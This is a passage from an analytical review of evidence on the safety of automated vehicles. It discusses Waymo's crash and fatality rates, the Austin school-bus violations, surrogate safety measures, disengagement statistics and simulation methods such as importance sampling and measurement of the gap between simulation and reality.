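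Counting crashes regardless of fault is useful when assessors want a measure that depends on few judgements. It also captures crashes that a car makes more likely without being legally responsible, for example by braking sharply in front of someone. In the institute's figures for two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front at a rate 91% below that of human drivers. Other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars at a rate 40% below the human benchmark, though the interval just includes no difference. The data therefore give no sign that unusual braking by Waymo's cars causes more rear-end crashes than human driving does.

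### Mileage and the operators that publish none

All of Waymo's crash rates depend on its own mileage figures. The company must report crashes but publishes its mileage voluntarily, and outside researchers can check the crash counts more easily than the mileage. If Waymo had overstated its mileage by 10%, its 82% advantage in injury crashes would only fall to 80%. The advantage would disappear only if the company had driven less than a fifth of the miles it claims.

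Missing mileage data is a much bigger obstacle for other operators. Teoh and colleagues judged that Cruise had 41 police-reportable crashes in driverless operation, but could not calculate a rate without the mileage. Chen and Shladover made an early comparison in San Francisco using reports to Californian regulators. Waymo had 14.1 crashes of any severity per million miles, while Cruise had about 59 in its pilot service and 64 in its later commercial service. Cruise's figures cover only about 750,000 miles, and Chen and Shladover ran no statistical tests. The gap is still large enough to show why Waymo's record is not reliable evidence about another company's cars.

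*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) includes every operator without needing its mileage, because it compares the mix of crash types in federal reports on automated cars with the mix in a national sample of police-reported crashes of human drivers. A language model sorted the written descriptions into the categories used for human crashes. The comparison covers 828 incidents from 2021 to 2024, of which 576 involved cars with no driver on board, under the broader of two definitions.

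Single-vehicle crashes made up a share of driverless crashes that was 0.19 to 0.56 times their share of human ones, depending on which crashes Jang counted. For crashes in which one vehicle turns across the path of another, the range was 0.23 to 0.46. Jang could not check the second result as thoroughly, because the structured data don't record which way the vehicles were heading. A smaller share also does not mean a lower rate, since a fleet could have as many single-vehicle crashes per mile as human drivers and still show a smaller share if it had more crashes of other kinds.

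The rear-end crashes allow a stronger inference. Each one has a striking and a struck vehicle, so across all human drivers the two roles occur equally often. In the more severe crashes, the automated cars struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle struck them (interval 5 to 23). Excluding Waymo's cars, the estimate was 14, but with a wider interval of 0 to 45. The method assumes that cars are struck in proportion to how much they drive, which would be wrong if the automated cars' driving style provoked rear-end crashes.

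Jang also found two problems with the federal data. Waymo enters "none" as the operator of a driverless car, but Cruise entered a remote operator. A researcher who selects only reports marked "none" for 2021 to 2024 gets 455 Waymo crashes and one from any other company. Towing is a poor measure of damage, because companies tow cars that can't resume automated driving after a minor impact. In 791 crashes only the automated car was towed, compared with 159 in which the other party's car was towed.

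The written descriptions may also be biased. The structured data list the automated car as the striking vehicle in 26 crashes, but the language model classified it that way in only seven of them from the text, even though it was instructed to rely on the point of contact. Jang attributes this to the way operators phrase their reports. The same phrasing could mislead a human reader, which is a reason for caution about studies that judge fault or severity from these descriptions.

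### Deaths

At the 2013 US rate used in RAND's mileage estimates, 271 million miles of driving would result in about 3 deaths. That rate covers all roads, including freeways and country roads, which are not part of Waymo's comparison. The institute's data are a closer match because they cover ordinary streets in the cities it studied. Human drivers there were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet would be involved in about 6 fatal crashes in 271 million miles.

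The number of fatal crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars is hard to establish. Teoh and colleagues found none in the 50 million miles to the end of 2024, but human drivers at the institute's rate would also have none over that distance about a third of the time. *Waymo Crash Data*, a page by a law firm, lists one fatal crash, in San Francisco on 19 January 2025, but it may not include later ones. Waymo's Safety Impact page does not count deaths separately, but its category for serious injury or death contains three crashes. The available figures therefore point to between one and three fatal crashes by June 2026, though Waymo's category would not yet include a crash for which the company has not obtained the police report.

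The conclusion depends on where in that range the number lies and on which benchmark an assessor uses.

| Fatal crashes in 271 million miles | Chance of so few at 2.2 per 100 million miles | Chance of so few at 1.09 per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 21% |
| 2 | 6% | 43% |
| 3 | 15% | 66% |

The fleet's rate would be significantly below the institute's with one fatal crash, but not with two or three. It would not be significantly below the national figure even with one. The national figure counts deaths, not vehicles in fatal crashes, so the last column is only a rough guide. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths.

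The steep fall in serious-injury crashes makes a low death rate plausible, but the death rate can't be calculated from it. Judging by the two benchmarks, roughly one in ten human crashes with a serious injury or death involves a death. At that ratio, we would expect 0.3 fatal crashes among Waymo's three, and there has been at least one. With numbers this small, the difference could easily be chance, or it could mean that Waymo's cars prevent serious injuries better than they prevent deaths.

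These miles could not have justified putting the cars on the road, whatever they eventually show about deaths. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and its cars covered 74,000 driverless miles there that year. Human drivers would average about 0.13 injury crashes over that distance, so even a record with no injury crashes would have been almost no evidence of safety. Kusano and colleagues say that retrospective studies cannot determine before a system's release whether it is safe. Waymo had to base its decision to release on driving with human operators, simulation and its safety case. The later record can show that the decision turned out well for injuries, and it gives some support to the process behind the decision.

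### The school-bus failures

Waymo reports that over 21 million miles in Austin, its cars had 84% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark and no crashes with a serious injury. But its cars also repeatedly failed to stop for school buses there.

By late November 2025, the Austin school district had recorded 19 cases that school year of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses. NHTSA had already opened an investigation in October, after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus. Waymo updated its software in November and filed a recall of about 3,000 cars in December. But the district recorded more violations after the update, and its total had passed 20 by the time the National Transportation Safety Board began its own investigation in January 2026.

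These violations caused no reported injuries, so they did not appear in the injury comparisons. Passing a stopped school bus endangers children, but most such passes end without a collision. The fleet could therefore break this requirement many times and still have a far better crash record than human drivers. The school district noticed the violations because it was looking for illegal passes, whether or not anyone got hurt.

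Calculating a failure rate from the twenty violations requires the number of stopped buses the cars met, which the public figures don't include. The rate would be 0.2% if the cars met 10,000 stopped buses and 2% if they met 1,000. Waymo could calculate it by searching its logs for stopped buses and checking the results against bus-camera footage to find any that its software failed to recognise.

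The same number is needed to judge the repair. The violations after the November update were enough to show that it had not completely solved the problem, but a period without violations would be harder to interpret. If the old failure rate was 2 in 1,000, a fleet with no repair would have about a 5% chance of meeting 1,500 stopped buses without an illegal pass. A summer without violations would mean very little, even if the fleet added tens of millions of miles, because few school buses run then.

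## Using near misses in place of accidents

Waymo vehicles illegally passed school buses in Austin, revealing a danger before anyone reported an injury. Road-safety researchers look for such warnings systematically by counting a surrogate measure, a more frequent event such as a near miss, and inferring the accident rate from it. If the inference were reliable, a developer could estimate in weeks an accident rate that would otherwise take hundreds of millions of miles of driving to measure. In practice, near misses are good for finding dangerous roads and behaviour, but they are weak evidence that a crash rate is below a limit.

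### From a count to a crash rate

The simplest way to estimate crashes from near misses is to assume a fixed ratio between them. The 100-Car study, which recorded everyday driving around Washington, D.C., captured 760 near-crashes and 68 crashes, according to *An Open Case-based Reasoning Framework for Personalized On-board Driving Assistance* (2022). *Harnessing Ambient Sensing & Naturalistic Driving Systems* (2020) analysed 6,881 near-crashes and 1,877 crashes from SHRP2, a later American study of about 3,400 drivers. If an automated fleet had 1,000 near-crashes, the 100-Car ratio would predict 89 crashes and the SHRP2 ratio 273. Nobody knows in advance which ratio, if either, applies to automated driving.

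*From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) cites two tests of whether near misses can stand in for crashes. Near misses and crashes should have similar causes, and their frequencies should be strongly correlated. The researchers checked the correlation for hard braking, using Google's Android Auto data for about 166,000 stretches of road in California and Virginia. In both states, roads with more hard braking had more crashes, even after the researchers allowed for road type, lanes and ramps. But the size of the effect differed about tenfold between the states. If their model uses natural logarithms, twice as much hard braking went with 17% more crashes in Virginia and 1.4% more in California.

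A road authority can therefore use hard braking to identify dangerous roads, but it needs local crash data to convert braking data into a crash rate. The study also compares roads with each other, so it doesn't show that an automated car that brakes hard less often will crash less often.

### Measuring how close a near miss came

Suppose a car is a distance $d$ behind a slower road user and the gap is closing at speed $\Delta v$. Researchers commonly use these measures:

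- **Time to collision** is the time until contact if neither changes speed, $d/\Delta v$.
- **Required deceleration** is the constant braking that just avoids contact if the road user ahead keeps the same speed, $\Delta v^2/(2d)$.
- **Post-encroachment time** applies to crossing paths. It is $t_2-t_1$, where $t_1$ is the moment one road user leaves a patch of road and $t_2$ the moment another reaches it.

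Suppose a car travelling at 15 metres per second is 15 metres behind a cyclist riding at 5 metres per second. The gap closes at 10 metres per second, so the time to collision is 1.5 seconds, a common threshold for a serious conflict. The required deceleration is $10^2/30$, or 3.3 metres per second squared, which is firm but ordinary braking. If the car starts braking half a second later, the gap is 10 metres and the required deceleration is 5 metres per second squared. If it starts a full second later, the required deceleration is 10 metres per second squared, which is more than most cars can manage on a dry road.

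A car in a slow queue, 3 metres behind the next one and closing at 2 metres per second, also has a time to collision of 1.5 seconds, but it needs to brake at only 0.67 metres per second squared to avoid contact. A count based on time to collision would treat the two cases as equally serious. It would also miss a car driving 5 metres behind a lorry at motorway speed, because the time to collision is infinite when both vehicles travel equally fast. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) points out that risky states like this never enter an analysis of conflicts.

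Post-encroachment time can make a dangerous event look harmless. If a car passes 1.2 seconds after a pedestrian has left its path, the value is 1.2 seconds. But if the car makes an emergency stop and then waits for the pedestrian to cross, the value may be 5 seconds. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (Salah, Li and Wang, 2026) notes that post-encroachment time can be calculated only once the event is over, whereas time to collision is available early enough to trigger a warning. It also reports that the usual calculation along a single line can differ by about 20% from one that uses the vehicles' full outlines and movements, even in critical cases.

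### Extrapolating to contact

Extreme value theory estimates the chance of a collision from the distribution of the most serious near misses, without assuming a fixed ratio of near misses to accidents. Hydrologists and meteorologists use it to estimate the chance of events more extreme than any on record. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) explains that the method needs no crash records, but assumes that the process is smooth enough to extrapolate beyond what anyone has observed.

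With time to collision as the measure, an analyst would proceed as follows:

1. Record the lowest time to collision in each encounter and put a minus sign in front, so that larger values are more dangerous and contact is at 0.
2. Choose a threshold $u$, such as −1.5 seconds, and keep only the encounters beyond it.
3. Fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the excesses $y$, the amounts by which those encounters pass the threshold:

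$$G(y)=1-\left(1+\xi\,\frac{y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

4. Calculate the chance $R$ that an encounter beyond the threshold reaches contact:

$$R=\left(1-\xi\,\frac{u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

5. Multiply $R$ by the number of such encounters in a year or a million miles.

The scale $\sigma$ describes how widely the excesses spread, and the shape $\xi$ describes how quickly very large excesses become rarer. When $\xi$ is negative, as it usually is in these studies, the distribution has an upper limit. If that limit falls short of contact, $R$ is zero.

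Suppose a fleet has 200 encounters per million miles with a time to collision below 1.5 seconds, and the fitted scale is 0.4. The predicted crash rate then depends heavily on the shape:

| Shape $\xi$ | Chance that such an encounter ends in contact | Predicted crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| −0.15 | 1 in 247 | 0.81 |
| −0.20 | 1 in 1,024 | 0.20 |
| −0.25 | 1 in 65,536 | 0.003 |
| −0.30 | 0 | 0 |

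With a shape parameter of −0.30, the model implies that no encounter can come closer than 0.17 seconds to a collision, and therefore that the fleet will never crash. Few datasets are large enough to distinguish reliably between these shapes.

The threshold is also hard to choose. One that is too lenient includes ordinary traffic, which biases the estimate, and one that is too strict leaves too few encounters to fit. *Bayesian hierarchical non-stationary hybrid modeling for threshold estimation in peak over threshold* (Yue, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual methods as subjective. Analysts either look for where a plot becomes roughly straight or keep a fixed share of the data, such as the most extreme 10% or 12%.

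### Checks against real crashes

In *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) compared predictions of this kind with police records for 2021 to 2023 at five junctions in Leeds. They took the near misses from simulations, running an hour of morning traffic five times for each junction with a model of driver behaviour trained on over 1,000 hours of real traffic. They made two predictions for each junction, one by averaging the predictions from the five runs and the other by pooling the near misses from all five. The table shows four of the junctions. At the fifth, both predictions fell within the interval.

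| Real crashes per year (95% interval) | Predicted, average of five runs | Predicted, pooled runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (0.21 to 2.92) | 1.79 | 0.01 |
| 0.67 (0.08 to 2.41) | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| 2.67 (1.15 to 5.25) | 4.25 | 2.11 |
| 0.33 (0.01 to 1.86) | 0.49 | 0.04 |

The averaged predictions were within the interval at all five junctions, and the pooled predictions were at three. This is weak evidence, because the junctions had only 17 crashes between them in three years and the intervals are therefore very wide. A guess of 1.5 crashes a year for every junction would also have been within all five intervals. At the junction in the top row, the same simulated near misses gave predictions that differ by a factor of 179. At another junction, the fitted shape ranged from −0.42 to −0.04 over the five runs, a wider range than in the invented example above.

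Another problem is that the printed formula multiplies $R$ by the number of observation periods in a year but not by the number of near misses in each period. If Liu and colleagues calculated it that way, their predictions are too low. They also treat all 8,760 hours of the year like the morning peak, which raises the predictions. The predictions may therefore agree with the police records partly because errors cancel out.

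Yue and colleagues used near misses from real traffic, recorded in 11 hours of video at three junctions in Surrey, British Columbia. Their models estimate the threshold between near misses and ordinary encounters together with the other parameters. They report that this predicted rear-end crashes better than choosing the threshold by the usual methods. But at one junction the estimated threshold ranged from about 1.2 to 1.5 seconds, depending on which distribution they assumed for ordinary encounters. The paper is also inconsistent about the total number of crashes, which is 43 in the text and 25 in the table.

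In *Simulating the Unseen*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) call surrogate measures "reliable for ranking relative severity but unreliable for quantifying absolute risk". They add that extreme value theory doesn't solve the problem, because its assumptions about the tail are hard to verify. The evidence from Leeds and Surrey fits that judgement. These models also predict contact of any severity, so a requirement on deaths would also need an estimate of how many crashes are fatal.

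Recent work applies the method to data from automated cars. Salah and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Anis and colleagues that used the cars' sensor data to estimate short-term crash risk on main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. A 2026 study extended this to near misses with kerbs and barriers. Both studies use the automated cars as moving sensors to estimate the risk on particular roads. To judge the cars themselves, a developer would have to model the cars' own encounters and compare the predictions with the crashes those cars actually had. Waymo's fleet has now had enough injury crashes to make that comparison worthwhile.

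### Why automated cars are a harder case

With human drivers, there is good reason to think that rear-end near misses and crashes have similar causes. *Modeling Lead-vehicle Kinematics For Rear-end Crash Scenario Generation* (2023) notes that a near-crash easily becomes a crash if the driver behind reacts more slowly or brakes less hard. People's reactions vary by small degrees, so there is no sharp line between near misses and crashes.

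Software's reaction times vary much less than human drivers', and a serious crash may begin when the software suddenly misjudges what is around it. The Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian because it had misclassified a collision. A careful analysis of how closely Cruise's cars followed other vehicles would not have revealed this risk. Near misses were also a poor guide to crashes in the Leeds simulation. The simulated drivers had fairly realistic near misses, but at one junction they crashed at a rate of 47,304 times a year, compared with 2.67 in reality. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the small number of crashes in the model's training data.

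A car can also have a near miss without recording one. If it calculates time to collision from its own detections and fails to detect a pedestrian, it can pass half a metre away from her and log no near miss. A car with a worse detector can therefore end up with a better record. Roadside cameras or lidar can count near misses independently, but only where someone has installed them, and a typical lidar unit covers a radius of about 100 metres. Salah and colleagues warn that tracking errors tend to cluster where road users are negotiating who goes first, which is where near misses happen.

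Finally, a developer can improve the measure without making the car safer. Software that leaves longer gaps on open roads will have fewer low times to collision, even if it is no better at detecting pedestrians. Rewarding a car for braking hard less often could make it less safe, because it may then brake too gently in an emergency. Uber's one-second delay before braking would have helped to keep the count of hard braking events low.

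### Disengagements

A disengagement is when a human takes over from the automation during a supervised test, either because the car detects a problem and hands over control or because the driver decides to intervene. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, describe disengagements as the most widely reported statistics on automated vehicles. Disengagements are far more common than serious accidents, and many are near misses, so a falling rate may seem to show that the cars are getting safer.

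Zhao and colleagues accept that the trend in disengagements is useful for planning. In earlier work, they fitted software reliability growth models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagement data. These models forecast failures while developers are still finding and fixing faults. They compared the forecasts with the actual results and used the errors to improve later forecasts. A company could use such a forecast to decide how much more road testing to schedule. But they argue that even an accurate forecast of disengagements cannot show that a car is safe enough.

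The takeover rate depends on the driver as well as the car. Drivers take over unnecessarily when they don't trust the car or find the ride uncomfortable. They also miss dangerous situations, and if no accident follows, nobody records them. Drivers may miss more of these situations as the automation improves, because they come to trust it and pay less attention.

Suppose a test fleet meets 100 dangerous situations, and its drivers take over in 90 of them. After an update, it meets 50 over the same distance, but the drivers have relaxed and take over in 35. Disengagements, the cases where a driver takes over, have fallen by 61%, while the number of dangerous situations that nobody dealt with has risen from 10 to 15. A driverless service would have no driver to deal with any of the 50.

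A second objection is that an update can make the car worse even when the rate has fallen over many versions. A safety decision concerns the newest version, about which there is the least evidence. If that version is much worse, a model that extrapolates the old trend will keep predicting improvement until the next failures occur.

Publishing the rate also gives companies a reason to lower it, for instance by telling drivers to intervene less readily. This could make the tests more dangerous.

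Zhao and colleagues suggest that better monitoring could help remove unnecessary takeovers from the log and add the dangerous situations that drivers missed. To base a safety claim on the trend, a developer would also need sound evidence that every update reduces dangerous failures. They say nobody has yet found a way to provide this evidence and that doing so may not be feasible.

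## Simulation as a complement to field tests

When a test driver takes over, the log can't show what the car would have done next, and a fleet may drive for years before it meets the most dangerous situations. Simulation helps with both problems. Developers use it to replay a real encounter with something changed, to vary a known scenario, and to estimate the probability of a rare failure. Simulation is good for studying how a car behaves in a given situation, but developers need field data to know how often that situation occurs.

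### Replaying real crashes

Waymo replays takeovers from its own test drives in simulation, as Schwall and colleagues described, and it has also simulated how its software would have driven in other people's crashes. For *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) started from all 107 fatal crashes between 2008 and 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, which is part of Waymo's service area. They left out crashes without usable records, crashes on roads with speed limits above 45 miles per hour, and road users that a Waymo car could not replace, such as motorcyclists. This left 72 crashes, in which the software replaced 91 drivers, one at a time. Of these drivers, 52 were initiators, who made the first unexpected move (such as running a red light), and 39 were responders, who had to react to it.

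An outside engineering firm reconstructed each crash without knowing what the reconstruction was for. Waymo then ran its current software with simulated sensors in a three-dimensional copy of the crash site. A Waymo car that keeps to the speed limit would reach the junction later than an original driver who was speeding, and might miss the other vehicle by luck. The researchers therefore chose a starting point from which the two would collide if neither reacted. They also made the test harder by assuming that the other road user would do nothing to avoid the crash. They ran each case five times and counted the worst outcome.

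| Driver replaced by Waymo's software | Cases | Crash avoided | Crash less severe | Crash unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

The perfect result for initiators is less impressive than it looks. These drivers had run red lights, turned across traffic without enough of a gap or drifted out of their lane. Software that obeys signals and stays in its lane avoids such crashes almost by design. The software may fail in quite different ways, as Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge, and a collection of human crashes can't include those failures.

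The responder cases are more informative. In 20 of the 32 crashes it avoided, the car needed no hard braking or sharp steering. In the four crashes it made less severe, another driver turned left across the car's path. The estimated risk of serious injury fell only from 48% to 37% in one of these, but from 11% to 0.7% in another. In the three unchanged crashes, someone hit the car from behind.

With only 39 cases, the true share of such crashes that the software would avoid could be anywhere from about 67% to 91%, even if the cases were a random sample. The simulated sensors always performed at their average level. The simulations also left out most of the surrounding traffic, which might have blocked the sensors' view of the danger. Some of the avoided crashes were close calls, so a small error in the reconstruction could have changed the outcome.

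There is also a selection effect, because every human driver in the set had crashed and almost any replacement would look better. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared the software with Waymo's model of an attentive driver. According to Waymo, the model copies the automated car's behaviour until the conflict begins, so the comparison covers only the emergency reaction. In 16 conflicts, the software prevented 12 crashes and removed 93% of the serious-injury risk, while the model prevented 10 and removed 84%.

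The numbers match the 2021 results, in which the car avoided 12 crashes with an urgent manoeuvre and made four less severe. So the follow-up seems to add a benchmark but no new cases. A difference of two crashes in 16 could easily be chance, and since the model avoided ten, an attentive driver could have avoided many of these crashes too.

### Varying a known scenario

A replay tests one version of an event. A developer has to change the conditions and run it again to find out how close the car came to failing.

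*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) did this for a car approaching a stop sign. The researchers, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, used a simulator to vary the fog, the sun's height, the distance to the sign and whether something partly hid it. They then measured how confidently five image-recognition models detected the sign. The models passed only if their average confidence was high enough while the car still had room to stop.

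At 30 miles per hour, with a reaction time of one second, the car travels 13 metres before it starts to brake. The formula gives a braking distance of 12 metres on dry asphalt and 37 metres on wet asphalt. Rain therefore nearly doubles the distance at which the car must recognise the sign, from 26 to 51 metres, not counting any effect of rain on the camera.

Poor light from fog or a low sun had the greatest effect on detection. Performance fell further when bad weather coincided with a partly hidden sign, and it was worse at longer distances. A developer can use these results to choose which conditions to test first on a real road. They don't give a miss rate for any real car, because the models were trained on a general collection of photographs and the comparison with real footage was only qualitative.

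Waymo varies scenarios on a much larger scale. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes a set of over 13,000 scenarios for San Francisco and Phoenix. To see if the set was broad enough, Waymo checked whether it already covered the dangers from test drives in which the operator had taken over and a simulation showed that a collision would otherwise have followed.

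The same tests can show whether a software update has made the car worse. One Waymo release braked earlier and had more simulated collisions than the previous version. But the release still met Waymo's acceptance criteria, which compare the car with a reference model of a human driver, so Waymo made no further changes.

### Estimating the probability of a rare failure

Neither replays nor variations give a failure rate, because the developer chose the scenarios. The simplest way to estimate one is to draw scenarios at random, with the same frequencies as on the road, and count the failures. If the true failure probability is $p$, then $n$ runs will contain about $np$ failures, give or take $\sqrt{np}$. The relative error $e$ is therefore about $1/\sqrt{np}$, and the tester needs

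$$n\approx\frac{1}{p\,e^{2}}$$

runs, the rule given by O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*. For a probability of 1 in a million and an error of 10%, this comes to 100 million runs, with about 100 failures among them. If each run took a minute, 1,000 processors would need 69 days. And 10% is only the typical error. To be 95% confident that the estimate is within 10% of the truth, the tester needs nearly four times as many runs.

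Importance sampling reduces this number. The tester simulates dangerous scenarios more often than they occur on the road and gives each failure a smaller weight to compensate. If a scenario $x$ has probability $p_0(x)$ on the road and $q(x)$ in the simulation, the estimate is

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w(x_i)\,I(x_i),\qquad w(x)=\frac{p_0(x)}{q(x)}$$

where $I(x_i)$ is 1 if the car fails in run $i$ and 0 if it doesn't.

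Suppose each run is an encounter with a pedestrian. The pedestrian steps out late in 1 encounter in 10,000, and the car hits the pedestrian in 1 in 100 of those encounters. It never hits anyone in other encounters, so the overall probability of a collision is 1 in a million. The tester makes the pedestrian step out late in half of the simulated encounters.

| Encounter | Share on the road | Share in the simulation | Weight |
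|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps out late | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2 | 0.0002 |
| All others | 9,999 in 10,000 | 1 in 2 | about 2 |

20,000 runs should produce about 10,000 late step-outs and 100 collisions. The estimate is then $100\times0.0002/20{,}000$, or 1 in a million, which is correct. Its typical error is about 10%, the same as 100 million ordinary runs would give.

### How importance sampling can hide a failure

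That saving depends on knowing in advance what makes the car fail. Suppose low sun also blinds the camera in 1 encounter in 100,000, and the car then always hits the pedestrian. The true probability is now 11 in a million. The tester hasn't thought of low sun, so it is as rare among the other simulated encounters as on the road.

There is about a 90% chance that no low-sun case appears in the 10,000 other encounters. The tester then reports a probability of 1 in a million with an error of about 10%, when the true probability is 11 in a million. If one low-sun collision does appear, its weight of 2 raises the estimate to about 101 in a million, which is nine times too high. The method is correct on average over many repetitions, but the tester normally has only one. If the tester had simulated only late step-outs, the low-sun failure could not have appeared.

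*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proves that a simulation can underestimate a system's failure rate without any warning. In the paper's example, a system fails when a normally distributed quantity is either very high or very low, and the tester samples only around the high values. The estimate leaves out the low failures, yet the usual check on its error suggests that it is accurate. If the system fails more than 5 standard deviations above the mean or more than 4.5 below it, for instance, the estimate will be about one-thirteenth of the true failure rate.

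### Automatic searches for failures

Real driving software has too many possible failures for a tester to choose the sampling distribution by hand. O'Kelly and colleagues automated the choice for a car on a simulated highway. They modelled the other drivers on US government recordings of traffic and counted a run as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a threshold. Their search runs a batch of scenarios, picks out the most dangerous (usually 1% to 20%), makes similar scenarios more likely in the next batch, and repeats.

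The search produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain sampling. This is much less than the 5,000-fold reduction in runs in the pedestrian example, where the tester already knew the weakness. Even a 20-fold reduction would still leave five million runs for a failure with a probability of 1 in a million. The search also ranks dangerous scenarios by how likely they are in ordinary traffic, which helps developers decide what to fix first.

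But a search that moves towards the failures it has already found can overlook others. In *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) try to prevent this by estimating an upper bound on the failure probability. They first train a neural network on a batch of runs to identify dangerous scenarios. The network may label safe scenarios as dangerous, but they design it never to miss a dangerous one. The sampler then concentrates on the most likely scenario in each dangerous region. A poorly trained network makes the bound higher than necessary but still valid.

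This guarantee assumes, roughly, that making a dangerous scenario more extreme never makes it safe. This is reasonable for braking, because a car that hits a pedestrian who steps out 10 metres ahead will also hit one who steps out 8 metres ahead. It is doubtful for a camera system, which may miss a pedestrian at one sun angle but detect the same pedestrian when the sun is lower.

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained the vehicles around the one being tested to make dangerous manoeuvres at critical moments. They removed uneventful stretches from the training data so that these vehicles learned mainly from moments that affect safety. They reported evaluations 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing, including some with a real car on a track reacting to virtual traffic.

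Finding crashes quickly is of little use if they don't resemble real ones. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) introduces CrashSim, which models how another driver forms an intention, notices the danger, reacts and collides. In real crashes, drivers mostly brake as the collision approaches. CrashSim reproduces this, but two alternative generators mostly had the other vehicle accelerate into the car under test. A failure caused by such unrealistic behavior may not be worth fixing. CrashSim can improve test scenarios, but it doesn't estimate how probable they are.

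### What simulation needs from the field

In the pedestrian example without low sun, the failure probability is how often pedestrians step out late multiplied by how often the car then hits them. Simulation estimates only the second number. If late step-outs are three times as common as the tester assumed, the true failure probability is three times the tester's estimate, and no number of simulated runs will reveal the error. O'Kelly and colleagues accept that their estimate is meaningful only if the model of ordinary traffic behind it is sound.

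Splitting the problem in two still saves a lot of driving. To measure the frequency of late step-outs to within 20% at 95% confidence, a team needs to record about 96 of them, which takes roughly 960,000 encounters, whereas recording 96 collisions would take 96 million encounters. The team can also collect the step-outs with human-driven cars before the automated one is ready, as long as pedestrians behave much the same around both.

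That proviso matters because the people in a simulation are also models. O'Kelly and colleagues note that recordings of human traffic do not show how people interact with automated cars. In the Leeds study of near misses, simulated drivers at one junction crashed thousands of times as often as real ones. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* describes the company's model of human behaviour as a subject of continuing research.

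A simulation's sensors and timing can also go wrong. *Using simulation*, by Ryan, Fetcher and Imai, describes tests of a self-driving golf cart with off-the-shelf simulation software. The simulated lidar ran so slowly that the team used only the 30 degrees directly ahead. The simulator needed about a minute to process 57 seconds of data, so it fell further behind the longer a test ran. Its timing also varied between runs, so the team could not repeat a test exactly. If a result had changed after a software update, they could not have assumed that the update caused it.

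The same team tried a half-real test, with the cart on rollers in a room and panels standing in for people and cars. They had to shorten the distances to fit the room, and the cart's vision sensors, fairly accurate in normal use, gave widely varying readings at such short range. Ryan and colleagues still thought a good simulator was worth having, since a realistic test site is complex and expensive. They recommend that a developer give reasons to trust that the simulation software is well built, that its sensor data closely match reality, and that both its passes and its failures are believable.

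### Measuring the reality gap

A team can measure the reality gap most directly with paired runs, putting the real car and the simulated car through the same scenario and comparing the outcomes. The gap can mislead the team in two ways, which *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) calls false confidence (a real failure doesn't appear in simulation) and false alarm (a simulated failure doesn't occur in reality).

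An invented set of 200 paired runs illustrates both:

| | Real car fails | Real car passes |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated car fails | 8 | 12 |
| Simulated car passes | 12 | 168 |

The real and simulated cars both fail in 10% of the scenarios, and their outcomes agree in 88%. Yet the simulator missed 12 of the 20 real failures and raised 12 false alarms. A team that compared only the two failure rates would have found no discrepancy. It makes sense to set a stricter limit on misses than on false alarms, because a missed failure could injure someone, while a false alarm wastes engineers' time.

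Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the reality gap, chosen from 4,195 publications. Of these, 76% try to reduce the gap and 94% report some form of measurement or validation. But only 61 studies, about a quarter, report measures for more than one of sensing, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. A study can therefore show that simulated images look realistic without showing that the simulated car would brake at the same moment as a real one. The survey also cites evidence that failures found in simulation carry over only partly to physical vehicles, and that different simulators can give different results for the same driver-assistance system.

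Using a real vehicle doesn't remove the whole gap between simulation and reality. Lambertenghi and colleagues divide a test into six components, each of which can be real or simulated: the road and weather, the other road users, the sensing, the car's estimate of its position, the steering and brakes, and the computer that runs the driving software. When a real car on a track brakes for a virtual pedestrian, the test provides good evidence about the brakes but none about whether the camera would have detected a real person.

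Paired runs are expensive, so a team may compare failure rates from separate sets of runs. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, propose accepting a simulator if there is at least a 95% probability that its estimated failure rate differs from the road estimate by no more than a set amount. In their invented example, a failure is a near miss and the allowed difference is 2 percentage points.

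| Attempt | Near misses on the road | Near misses in simulation | Probability that the rates differ by at most 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First simulator | 17 of 500 (3.4%) | 45 of 2,000 (2.25%) | 83% |
| Same simulator, more runs | 17 of 500 (3.4%) | 102 of 4,000 (2.55%) | 91% |
| Improved simulator | 17 of 500 (3.4%) | 58 of 2,000 (2.9%) | just over 95% |

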